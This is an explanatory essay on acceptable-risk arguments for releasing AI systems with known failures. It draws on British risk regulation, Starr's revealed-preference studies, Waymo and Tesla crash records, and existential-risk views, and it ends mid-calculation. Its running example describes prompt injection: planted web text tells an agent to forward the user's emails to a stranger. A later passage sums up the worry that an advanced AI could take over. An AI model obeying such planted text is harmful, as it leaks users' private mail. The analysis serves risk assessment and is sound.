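# Acceptable-risk arguments for releasing AI systems with uncontrolled failures

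## What acceptable risk means, and the argument in outline

In an acceptable-risk argument for releasing an AI system, the developer admits that the system can fail in ways nobody can yet reliably prevent, but claims that taking the remaining risk is justified. Operators of nuclear plants and chemical works argued this way long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them and their regulators. Several of these terms, especially "safe", sound like measurements but include a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

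### Hazard, risk and what is left over

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser and an email account. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and an outsider has planted text on one of the pages it opens. The text tells any AI agent to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows the planted instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

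Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes between a hazard and a risk, though in everyday speech the agent is both. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential for harm that lies in the nature of a thing, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will affect someone or something of value in a specified way. The agent's hazard is that it has access to a mailbox and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. This hazard exists even when the agent is switched off, but the risk depends on what people do with the agent.

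*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a harmful event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the agent, exposure is the number of unfamiliar pages it opens while logged in to something valuable. The harmful event is the agent reading planted text and acting on it. The damage is avoidable if, for example, the user must approve each email before the agent sends it.

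The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them:

expected harm = N × p × q × (1 − c) × S

Here N is the number of pages opened, p the share of them with planted text, q the chance that the agent acts on that text, c the chance that something stops the action in time, and S the average loss when nothing does. To use invented figures, suppose that all copies of the agent together open ten million pages a day and that one page in 100,000 has planted text, so the agents meet 100 such pages a day. An early version acts on half of them and nothing stops it, so 50 hijacks succeed each day. The developer then trains the model to act on only one in twenty and adds an approval step that catches four of every five remaining attempts, which leaves one successful hijack a day.

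That one hijack a day, together with the loss it causes, is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. The training and the approval step are mitigations, which are measures that lower the probability or severity of a harm. Telling people about the harm is different, because a warning lowers the risk only if users act on it, such as by logging out of their email before they let the agent browse. ISO/IEC rank safer design first among the ways of reducing risk, protective devices second and information for users last, and they add that information must not replace the other two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly reserves "mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. It excludes transferring a risk to someone else and simply accepting it, both of which general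 business standards count as ways of treating a risk.

One hijack a day is also the agent's absolute risk, which is the total risk it poses regardless of what else is on the market. Its marginal risk is what it adds to the risk from systems people can already get. Suppose a rival's agent is hijacked twice a day on the same workload, and every user of the new agent would otherwise have used the rival's. Releasing the new agent then prevents one hijack a day, so its marginal risk is negative, even though its own users still suffer one a day. If those users would otherwise have used no agent at all, the marginal risk is the full one a day. Marginal risk therefore depends on what would have happened without the agent, which testing the agent can't show.

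An uncontrolled failure mode is a known way in which a system goes wrong that its developer cannot yet reliably prevent or contain. Prompt injection in the example qualifies, because the developer has tried the defenses it knows and some hijacks still succeed. The invented figures are slightly favorable to the developer, since an attacker whose text stops working can write a new one, so q can change. A crash on a badly formatted page does not qualify, because a programmer can reproduce and repair it. An undiscovered fault does not qualify either. Acceptable-risk arguments concern harm that a developer can foresee, at least in kind, when it decides to release.

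### What the word "safe" contains

Engineers usually call something safe when its risk is acceptable, whereas most people take "safe" to mean that nothing bad will happen. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 edition of the same guide defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) distinguishes an absolute sense of safety, in which no risk is tolerable, from a relative sense, in which a low enough risk is. To avoid confusion, ISO and IEC advise standards writers to drop the word "safety" where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

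The classic source for the weaker sense is William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which grew out of a study under the US National Academy of Sciences. *Public safety* (Davis, 1976), an editorial in *Physics Today*, draws on the book to argue that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk but cannot establish that something is safe. Calling something safe means deciding that its risk is acceptable, and on this view that decision belongs to the public or its representatives.

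Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, which is almost unchanged from Lowrance's definition. He adds that acceptability is always relative to someone and to something else, so a safety claim is incomplete until it specifies both. He regards acceptability as a social matter and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to help judge it.

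Two people can therefore agree on every number in the hotel example and still disagree about whether the agent is safe, without either being wrong about the facts. One may think the agent's convenience justifies one hijacking a day across ten million pages, while the other thinks it doesn't justify the harm to whoever loses a mailbox that day. A developer that calls the agent safe is both reporting an estimate of the risk and judging that risk acceptable.

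Confusingly, many AI researchers also use "safety" to mean alignment, which is the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats alignment as a requirement about what a system is for, and objects to developers who count a system as safe because it does what they intended. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the same distinction in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, where safety in the engineers' sense concerns the harm that arises as a system works towards its purpose. For example, an agent that finds the cheapest hotel nearly every time may still be unsafe because it leaks its user's emails in the process.

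### Accepted and acceptable

A risk is acceptable if running it is justified, which does not follow from the fact that people accept it. They may have no alternative, not know the risk exists, or have no say in the matter. Official definitions do not always make this distinction. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. A quick reader could conclude that a product's risk is acceptable because millions of people use it.

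The American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt to infer which risks are acceptable from those society already tolerates. In 1969, his *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* proposed that society had already found acceptable balances between the benefits and harms of technology, "empirically by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, a researcher could recover those balances from accident statistics without asking people what risks they would accept. Starr estimated the risk of death and the money value of the benefit for a range of activities, and sorted them into voluntary and involuntary ones. The involuntary group was motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards.

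He drew three hedged conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk people accepted seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit (R ∝ B³), so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. And people seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease.

Starr's numbers did not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis on his data. Part of the case for the third power rested on miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the job. But part of a miner's wage pays for the work itself, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the curve became roughly a straight line. For voluntary activities as a whole, they found a power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, they left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned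 no benefit, and got something like the sixth power from the three remaining points. The two fitted curves crossed, so no constant factor of 1,000 could separate them. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk altogether are important to whether people accept it. This part of Starr's result has held up better than the factor of 1,000.

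Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues raised a more basic difficulty with Starr's use of behaviour to infer what risks people accept. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the present risk, acceptable risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies. If Starr's inference were correct, the respondents should have found existing risks about right, but on the whole they found them too high. They also saw little relation between an activity's present risk and its benefit, though they would accept greater risk from activities they thought more beneficial. Starr therefore had a point about the trade-off people want, but his statistics measured existing risks, which people did not necessarily find acceptable.

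The survey's 76 respondents all belonged to one organisation, so they don't represent the American public, and they didn't have to act on their answers. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr's method is better in this second respect because it uses decisions people actually made. But they also pointed out that accident records show the actual level of a risk, not what people believed it was at the time. Someone who lets an AI agent use the web without having heard of prompt injection has accepted that risk only in a very weak sense.

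Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a critical guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argued that no risk is too small to need justification. He held that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits of the technology that creates it, and that nobody should decide whether it is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed.

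### The British tolerability scheme

Few regulators have put figures on acceptable risk as openly as HSE, which first published its scheme for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards. The scheme sorts risks into three regions. The boundaries below are for one person's risk of death in one year.

| Risk of death per person per year | Region | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
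| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The activity stops, unless its operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable | The operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing further, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

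The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because it applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr recommended the same upper bound, about 1 in 10,000 a year, for nuclear power. For comparison, HSE put the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Under a separate limit for single industrial sites, an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

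HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because public concern usually decides the matter first. In the late 1990s, for example, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, and the average over the whole population did not show who bore the risk.

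Unlike ISO and IEC, HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. A risk is tolerable if society as a whole is willing to live with it for certain benefits, confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled. Some of the people exposed may still object to it.

The scheme depends heavily on the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, says that a risk in the middle region, though under the limit, is tolerable only when it is ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 English court case about a coal mine. It requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it further unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the gain. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure is still compulsory when its burden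 is somewhat greater than its benefit. A developer under this rule could not leave out an approval step that takes users a few seconds and stops four hijacks in five, but it could probably decline to have a person check every page before the agent opens it.

According to HSE, the top of the scheme rests on equity and the rest mainly on utility. Above the upper limit, benefits to others, however large, do not normally justify exposing a person to the risk. Below that limit, costs and benefits help determine whether the risk is acceptable.

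None of these figures transfers directly to AI, because they concern deaths and an AI failure may cause a different kind of harm, such as a stolen mailbox. They illustrate a risk tolerance, which is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before a system is withheld. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that no public body has agreed on a risk tolerance for AI and that developers have set their own, sometimes with barely any detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for promising to bring risks to an "acceptable" level that it never defines.

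ALARP may transfer to AI better than the numerical limits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), recommends it for the most advanced models. If a model has any chance of ending human civilisation, and that loss counts as infinite, then probability times severity is also infinite and cannot be compared with the benefits. Applying ALARP avoids this problem because it means asking what more the developer could reasonably do. In HSE's scheme, though, that question normally arises only for risks already below the upper limit.

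### The argument in five premises

Spelled out in full, the case for releasing a system with an uncontrolled failure mode has five premises.

1. No useful technology is free of failure.
2. The expected benefits of release exceed the expected harm, compared with waiting.
3. People will notice the remaining failures and correct them before they grow.
4. Holding the system back would not lower the total risk, because others will go ahead anyway.
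5. The developer may make this decision on behalf of the people exposed.

The standards bodies support the first, holding that all products and systems include hazards "and, therefore, some level of residual risk". In the argument, it is the reason for rejecting the demand for a perfect system. For example, guaranteeing that an agent never acts on planted text might require preventing it from opening any web page.

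The second is a comparison between two courses of action. Write B for expected benefit and H for expected harm, both in the same units, and it becomes:

B(release now) − H(release now) > B(wait) − H(wait)

Waiting also has benefits and harms. Users go without the agent for some months, but perhaps then get one that is harder to hijack. To state the premise fully, a developer has to specify how long the wait would be and what would happen during it.

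The idea that failures get noticed and corrected resembles Starr's picture of a society that learns by trial and error. AI developers call the policy based on this idea iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what happens to make the next ones safer. If the first hijacks lead to a repair within days, the harm term on the left of the inequality shrinks.

The appeal to what others will do raises H(wait) on the right-hand side. If a rival is about to release a similar agent, waiting no longer prevents the harm from hijacks. Here the argument also shifts from absolute to marginal risk. Khlaaf and Myers West find the same reasoning applied to states by advocates of rapid military use of AI, who point to a race with China.

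Only the last premise concerns authority. A man who correctly calculates that rewiring his neighbour's house would benefit her still needs her permission to do it. Developers seldom state this premise, perhaps because they take it for granted when they release a system. Whether the people exposed must consent, or whether something less is enough, is a question in the ethics of risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm by one's own act. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's firm view that, in a democracy, technologists should present the size of the risk and leave the decision to others.

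Developers rarely set out all five premises. One company may write that no system is perfect and that it will keep improving its own, which covers the first and third premises but not whether the benefits are worth the harm in the meantime. Another may point only to its competitors. The fact that every technology fails sometimes shows only that zero failures cannot be the standard, and a developer who wants to defend a particular release still has to supply the rest of the argument.

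## The argument that benefits outweigh the failures

The first premise, that no useful technology is free of failure, only rules out perfection as the standard. The second premise then has to show that release does more good than the alternative. For ordinary harms, meaning injuries, thefts and other losses that are serious but limited, this is a subtraction:

net gain from release = [B(release) − H(release)] − [B(A) − H(A)]

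As before, B is expected benefit and H is expected harm. A is whatever would happen without the release, which could be a few more months of development, a person doing the same job, an older product, or nothing. A release that is a gain under one choice of A can be a loss under another.

Driverless cars are the strongest case for the argument, partly because passengers get nearly the same benefit whether a person or a computer drives. The comparison is then between the harm caused by human drivers and the harm caused by computers. Both are measured in the same units, so nobody has to decide how much convenience is worth an injury.

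### Choosing the alternative

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes its crash record alongside an estimate for human drivers on comparable streets. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. If each driverless mile replaced one that a person would have driven, Waymo's cars avoided about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles.

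Some didn't, since some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between fares. Let s be the share of driverless miles that replace human-driven ones, and suppose that the other miles would have caused no crashes at all:

injury crashes avoided per million miles = 3.77s − 0.67

The result is positive when s is above roughly 0.18. On these figures, Waymo's service reduces injuries if at least about one in five of its miles replaces human driving, which seems likely. If all its passengers would otherwise have stayed at home, the service would only add injuries.

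Comparing Waymo's cars with good drivers is a harder test, because the human figure includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on driving as it is now, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. As a rough test, Waymo's cars do better than any group of drivers whose injury crash rate on those streets is more than 18% of the average driver's.

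Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn against comparing a new automated car in fair weather with an average human driver, whose car is about 12 years old and who also drives in snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies fivefold by road type alone. Waymo adjusts its comparisons for location, and an insurance study it cites suggests that the age of the cars explains little of its advantage. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven models.

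Whether driver assistance appears to make a car safer can depend on which car it is compared with. Koopman and Widen describe one such case, which they call a risk subsidy. As an invented example, suppose that average cars have 100 crashes over some distance, while a new model with automatic emergency braking has 80 when a person drives it and 90 when its automation is on. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than average, although switching on the automation makes the car more dangerous. This may also happen in practice. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall (2023), which estimated that early users of one driver-assistance feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

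### Musk's claim and RAND's model

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a moral version of the argument in July 2016. Tesla was already selling Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer*, Musk wrote that Autopilot was already significantly safer than a person driving alone when used correctly, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or legal liability.

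There was little evidence for Musk's claim. In the plan that contained it, Tesla gave the baseline as one death per 89 million miles of American driving and noted that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance. Average drivers would cause about two deaths over 178 million miles. If Autopilot were exactly as dangerous as they are, it would still have about a one in seven chance of covering those miles without killing anyone, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that it was safer than average drivers. Musk's claim also condemns only delay for the sake of reputation or liability, not delay to make the system safer.

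A year later, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, tried to estimate the harm of waiting for safer automated cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary for general readers, explains two of the 500 futures they modelled.

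In one future, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of the miles that Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other future, regulators insist on near perfection and sales start in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. Across the 500 futures, early release usually saves more lives in the short term and always does in the long term.

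Most of this benefit comes from the assumption that cars improve by driving, so putting more of them on the road makes them safer sooner. In the first scenario, the cars are nearly perfect five years before the stricter policy would let anyone buy one. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do about as well if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible.

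Waymo's record suggests that large improvement from limited driving was more plausible than RAND thought. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million driverless miles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. The record is an imperfect test of RAND's model because Waymo chose its streets and the model counts deaths, not injuries. Waymo also learned on public roads, so its record doesn't support keeping the cars in a laboratory. But it shows that a developer can release a system narrowly and improve it a great deal before selling it to everyone, an option that neither of RAND's two policies includes.

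The model also doesn't support releasing a system that is worse than what it replaces, because the cars are already safer than the average driver in every policy it compares. Koopman and Widen discuss the bolder claim that accepting extra deaths now is justified if it brings safer cars sooner. They object that this puts today's road users at risk for a benefit that future road users may not get.

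Kalra herself was more cautious than the headline numbers. She thought a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She also admitted that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached any given threshold. (Her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

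Backlash was a real danger. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries over 271.3 million miles, while average human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance on the same streets. The reduction was much larger for some kinds of crash than for others.

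| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The best independent check is a study by Teoh and his colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes by driverless cars, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read hundreds of incident reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The result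 varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more than human drivers in Austin, where there were few crashes.

Injuries fell partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody in them, so there were fewer people to hurt. But empty cars can't explain the whole drop, because by Waymo's count crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and an airbag goes off whether or not the seat is occupied.

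Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate that Koopman and Widen give, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have caused about four deaths over the same distance. The 95% drop in serious injuries makes it reasonable to infer that these cars already save lives, but no one has yet measured a reduction in deaths.

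The figures also leave out freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from them, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, the second such halt in California that year. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one without a fix.

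Driving into construction zones is an uncontrolled failure in the sense used here, because it kept happening after Waymo tried to correct it. The regulator acted before the problem showed up in the injury figures, and an 82% reduction on city streets did not resolve it. A system can be much safer than people overall and still have a specific fault that nobody should allow on the road.

### What 82% fewer crashes does not settle

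Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100. Some of those 18 might also have happened with a human at the wheel. If all of them would have, the cars prevent 82 crashes and cause no new ones. If none would have, the cars prevent all 100 and cause 18 new ones. The net reduction is 82 in both cases, so we can't tell from crash statistics alone which is closer to the truth.

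Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In the IIHS sample, the other driver usually ran into the Waymo, and this kind of crash was only 40% less common than for human drivers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these drivers might have hit any car in front of them, but others may have hit the Waymo because it braked where a person would have kept going.

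Cruise's crash in San Francisco, which Koopman analyzes in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, is a clearer example. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. An inattentive human driver might have done the same. But the car then started moving again to pull over and dragged her along the street underneath it, which no reasonable driver would have done. Koopman expects the public to judge driverless cars by such cases and to give the companies almost no credit for crashes that didn't happen.

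He is probably right about what the public will accept, but the statistics still matter to anyone deciding whether a release is justified, because the people who were spared are just as real even though nobody can name them. The net figure can't show that nobody is worse off, however. Waymo's data are reassuring for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom its cars hurt far less often than human drivers do, but its table has no row for road workers. How much it matters morally if risk moves from one group to another is a separate question from whether the total falls.

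### Tesla's record

The case for Tesla's driver-assistance systems is much weaker, mainly because the evidence is worse. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes heavily redacted federal filings that report three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving engaged. A year earlier, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), reposted from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

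Crash counts can't show whether a driving system is safer than a human driver without matching mileage and a fair comparison group. They also don't establish who was to blame. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that, in one fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

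Courts have instead considered whether Tesla wronged particular people. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded $243 million over a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash, and in February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026). Tesla has since settled other cases before trial. One, described in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026), concerned a pedestrian in Arizona, who had never agreed to use the system.

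Another settlement came in September 2026, over a crash that killed the driver of a Model S. The car hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles an hour with Autopilot on. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and had let the plaintiffs rely on Musk's statement that the system was "probably better" than a human driver.

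This case shows a weakness in Musk's condition that people use Autopilot correctly. If a product's name and its maker's statements encourage drivers to trust it too much, incorrect use is a foreseeable effect of selling it, and the resulting crashes belong in H(release). A fair estimate should use drivers' actual behavior in both terms of the subtraction.

### Do chatbots and agents meet the same conditions?

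Driverless cars suit the argument for three reasons. Police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, so there is a measured baseline for comparison. Injury crashes are hard to miss and companies must report them by law, so the failures can be counted. And a crash usually hurts a few people and then ends, so the losses are bounded.

Even here the argument fits imperfectly. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in crash data. Koopman and Widen add that every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so a bad software update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many crashes at once.

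*Ethical dilemmas should not halt the rollout of AI. Here’s why*, a 2017 World Economic Forum article, extends the argument from road deaths to hospital errors and then to AI in general. It argues that a small chance of failure is no reason to halt a technology that could save millions of people. But it also mentions software that rated an 18-year-old Black girl with no record as a higher risk than an older white man who had served time for attempted armed robbery. The lives that driverless cars might save don't justify using that software, which needs to be compared separately with the judges it advises.

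A general-purpose chatbot has no single baseline because it replaces different things for different people. Suppose 1,000 people ask it about a symptom that needs urgent care, and it wrongly reassures 50 of them (the figures are invented). If they would otherwise have phoned a nurse who would have wrongly reassured 20, the chatbot leaves 30 more people in danger. If they would otherwise have asked nobody, and 200 would have ignored the symptom, it leaves 150 fewer in danger. The developer usually doesn't know what a user would otherwise have done.

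Failures are also harder to count. The developer may have a record of the conversation, but not of whether the person went to hospital. The owner of a hijacked mailbox may never connect the theft with a hotel web page that an agent opened a week earlier. A lack of reported harm is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a car, because people usually notice when a car injures someone.

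The losses from agents are also less bounded. A thief who takes over an email account can use it to reset the passwords to a bank account and an employer's systems, and text that hijacks one copy of an agent will probably hijack others. When a few rare events could account for most of the total harm, the average over an uneventful year can be far too low. Losses as large as human extinction create further problems for the formula.

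Chatbots may well do much more good than harm, and a developer could test this for a narrow use. A hospital, for example, could assign some patients to a chatbot and others to its usual nurse line, then count the emergencies each one misses, with the nurse line as the baseline. It could limit the harm by having nurses check the riskiest cases. But the result would support only that use. The driverless-car argument doesn't require comparing unrelated uses, but a developer that releases one model for every purpose would need to add up its benefits and harms across all of them, weighing help with homework against stolen savings.

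### Early cars and aircraft

Defenders of early release often point out that the first cars and aeroplanes were dangerous, and that a society that had insisted on safety first would have had neither. These examples fairly support the first premise, but their support for the second is weakened by hindsight, since people choose examples from technologies that turned out well.

The two histories also differ in who was at risk. Most of those who died in early aircraft were pilots or passengers who had chosen to fly. Cars killed bystanders from the start, and in American cities in the 1920s most of the people they killed were pedestrians, many of them children, who gained little from the traffic. AI agents resemble cars in putting bystanders at risk, because the emails in a hijacked mailbox include other people's secrets.

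People learned the dangers of aircraft and cars by using them, but it often took a law, a lawsuit or a public scandal to make manufacturers act on those dangers. The United States began federal licensing of pilots and aircraft in 1926. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and killed 128 people, Congress created a new aviation agency with authority over air traffic. Americans had been driving for over half a century before carmakers faced a comparable federal law in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused them of neglecting dangers they knew about.

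The Comet, the first jet airliner, is the closest parallel to releasing a system with an uncontrolled failure mode. One broke up in flight in January 1954. The airline grounded the rest, made dozens of modifications to cover every cause its engineers could think of, and resumed flights in March without having found the actual cause. A second Comet broke up two weeks later. The British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate only after this second accident, and investigators traced the failure to metal fatigue by repeatedly pressurizing a fuselage in a tank of water until it burst.

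Those decades produced national crashworthiness standards for ordinary cars, which Fraade-Blanar, in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, describes as an imperfect but common floor for safety. She notes that the traditional federal standards don't address automated driving systems. That gap is already causing practical difficulties. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, partly to find out how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some of the standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

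## The cost of delay and the risk of catastrophe

Crash statistics can help test premise 2, that release does more good than waiting, because the losses are limited and survivors can count them. Some AI researchers fear a failure that would kill everyone, which no one could study afterwards. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, sets out the usual reasoning. People can probably build machines that far surpass them in every ability needed to take over the world, perhaps soon. Such a machine may put other goals above human lives unless its developers find a way to give it human values. They have no reliable way to do that yet, so the failure would be uncontrolled.

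Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that September, when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. The hopes are just as large, and include cures for every disease, centuries of life and enormous wealth. With such high stakes on both sides, whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends mostly on which benefits and harms one counts.

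### A price for knowledge

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%, which is 200 times the yearly risk of death that HSE sets as its upper limit for members of the public.

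Curiosity was his main reason, but he had others. He thought that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who were certain they were saving the world, had prolonged the use of fossil fuels and so brought on today's climate crisis. He also thought that AI might help with dangers humanity already faces. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at far more than 2%, even before accounting for AI. He gave about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. This 2% is separate from his Faust parameter, which has the same value. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

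The argument that AI could reduce other dangers is the best of these reasons, because it compares one extinction risk with another. If AI removes more extinction risk than it adds, even someone with no interest in the Big Bang should want it. But Aaronson had no measurement of either amount, and he admitted that any defence of his figures might rely on made-up numbers.

### Dying while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction a serious academic subject, gives a stronger reason for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that waiting isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

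His calculation counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching now beats never launching when

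(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97.1%

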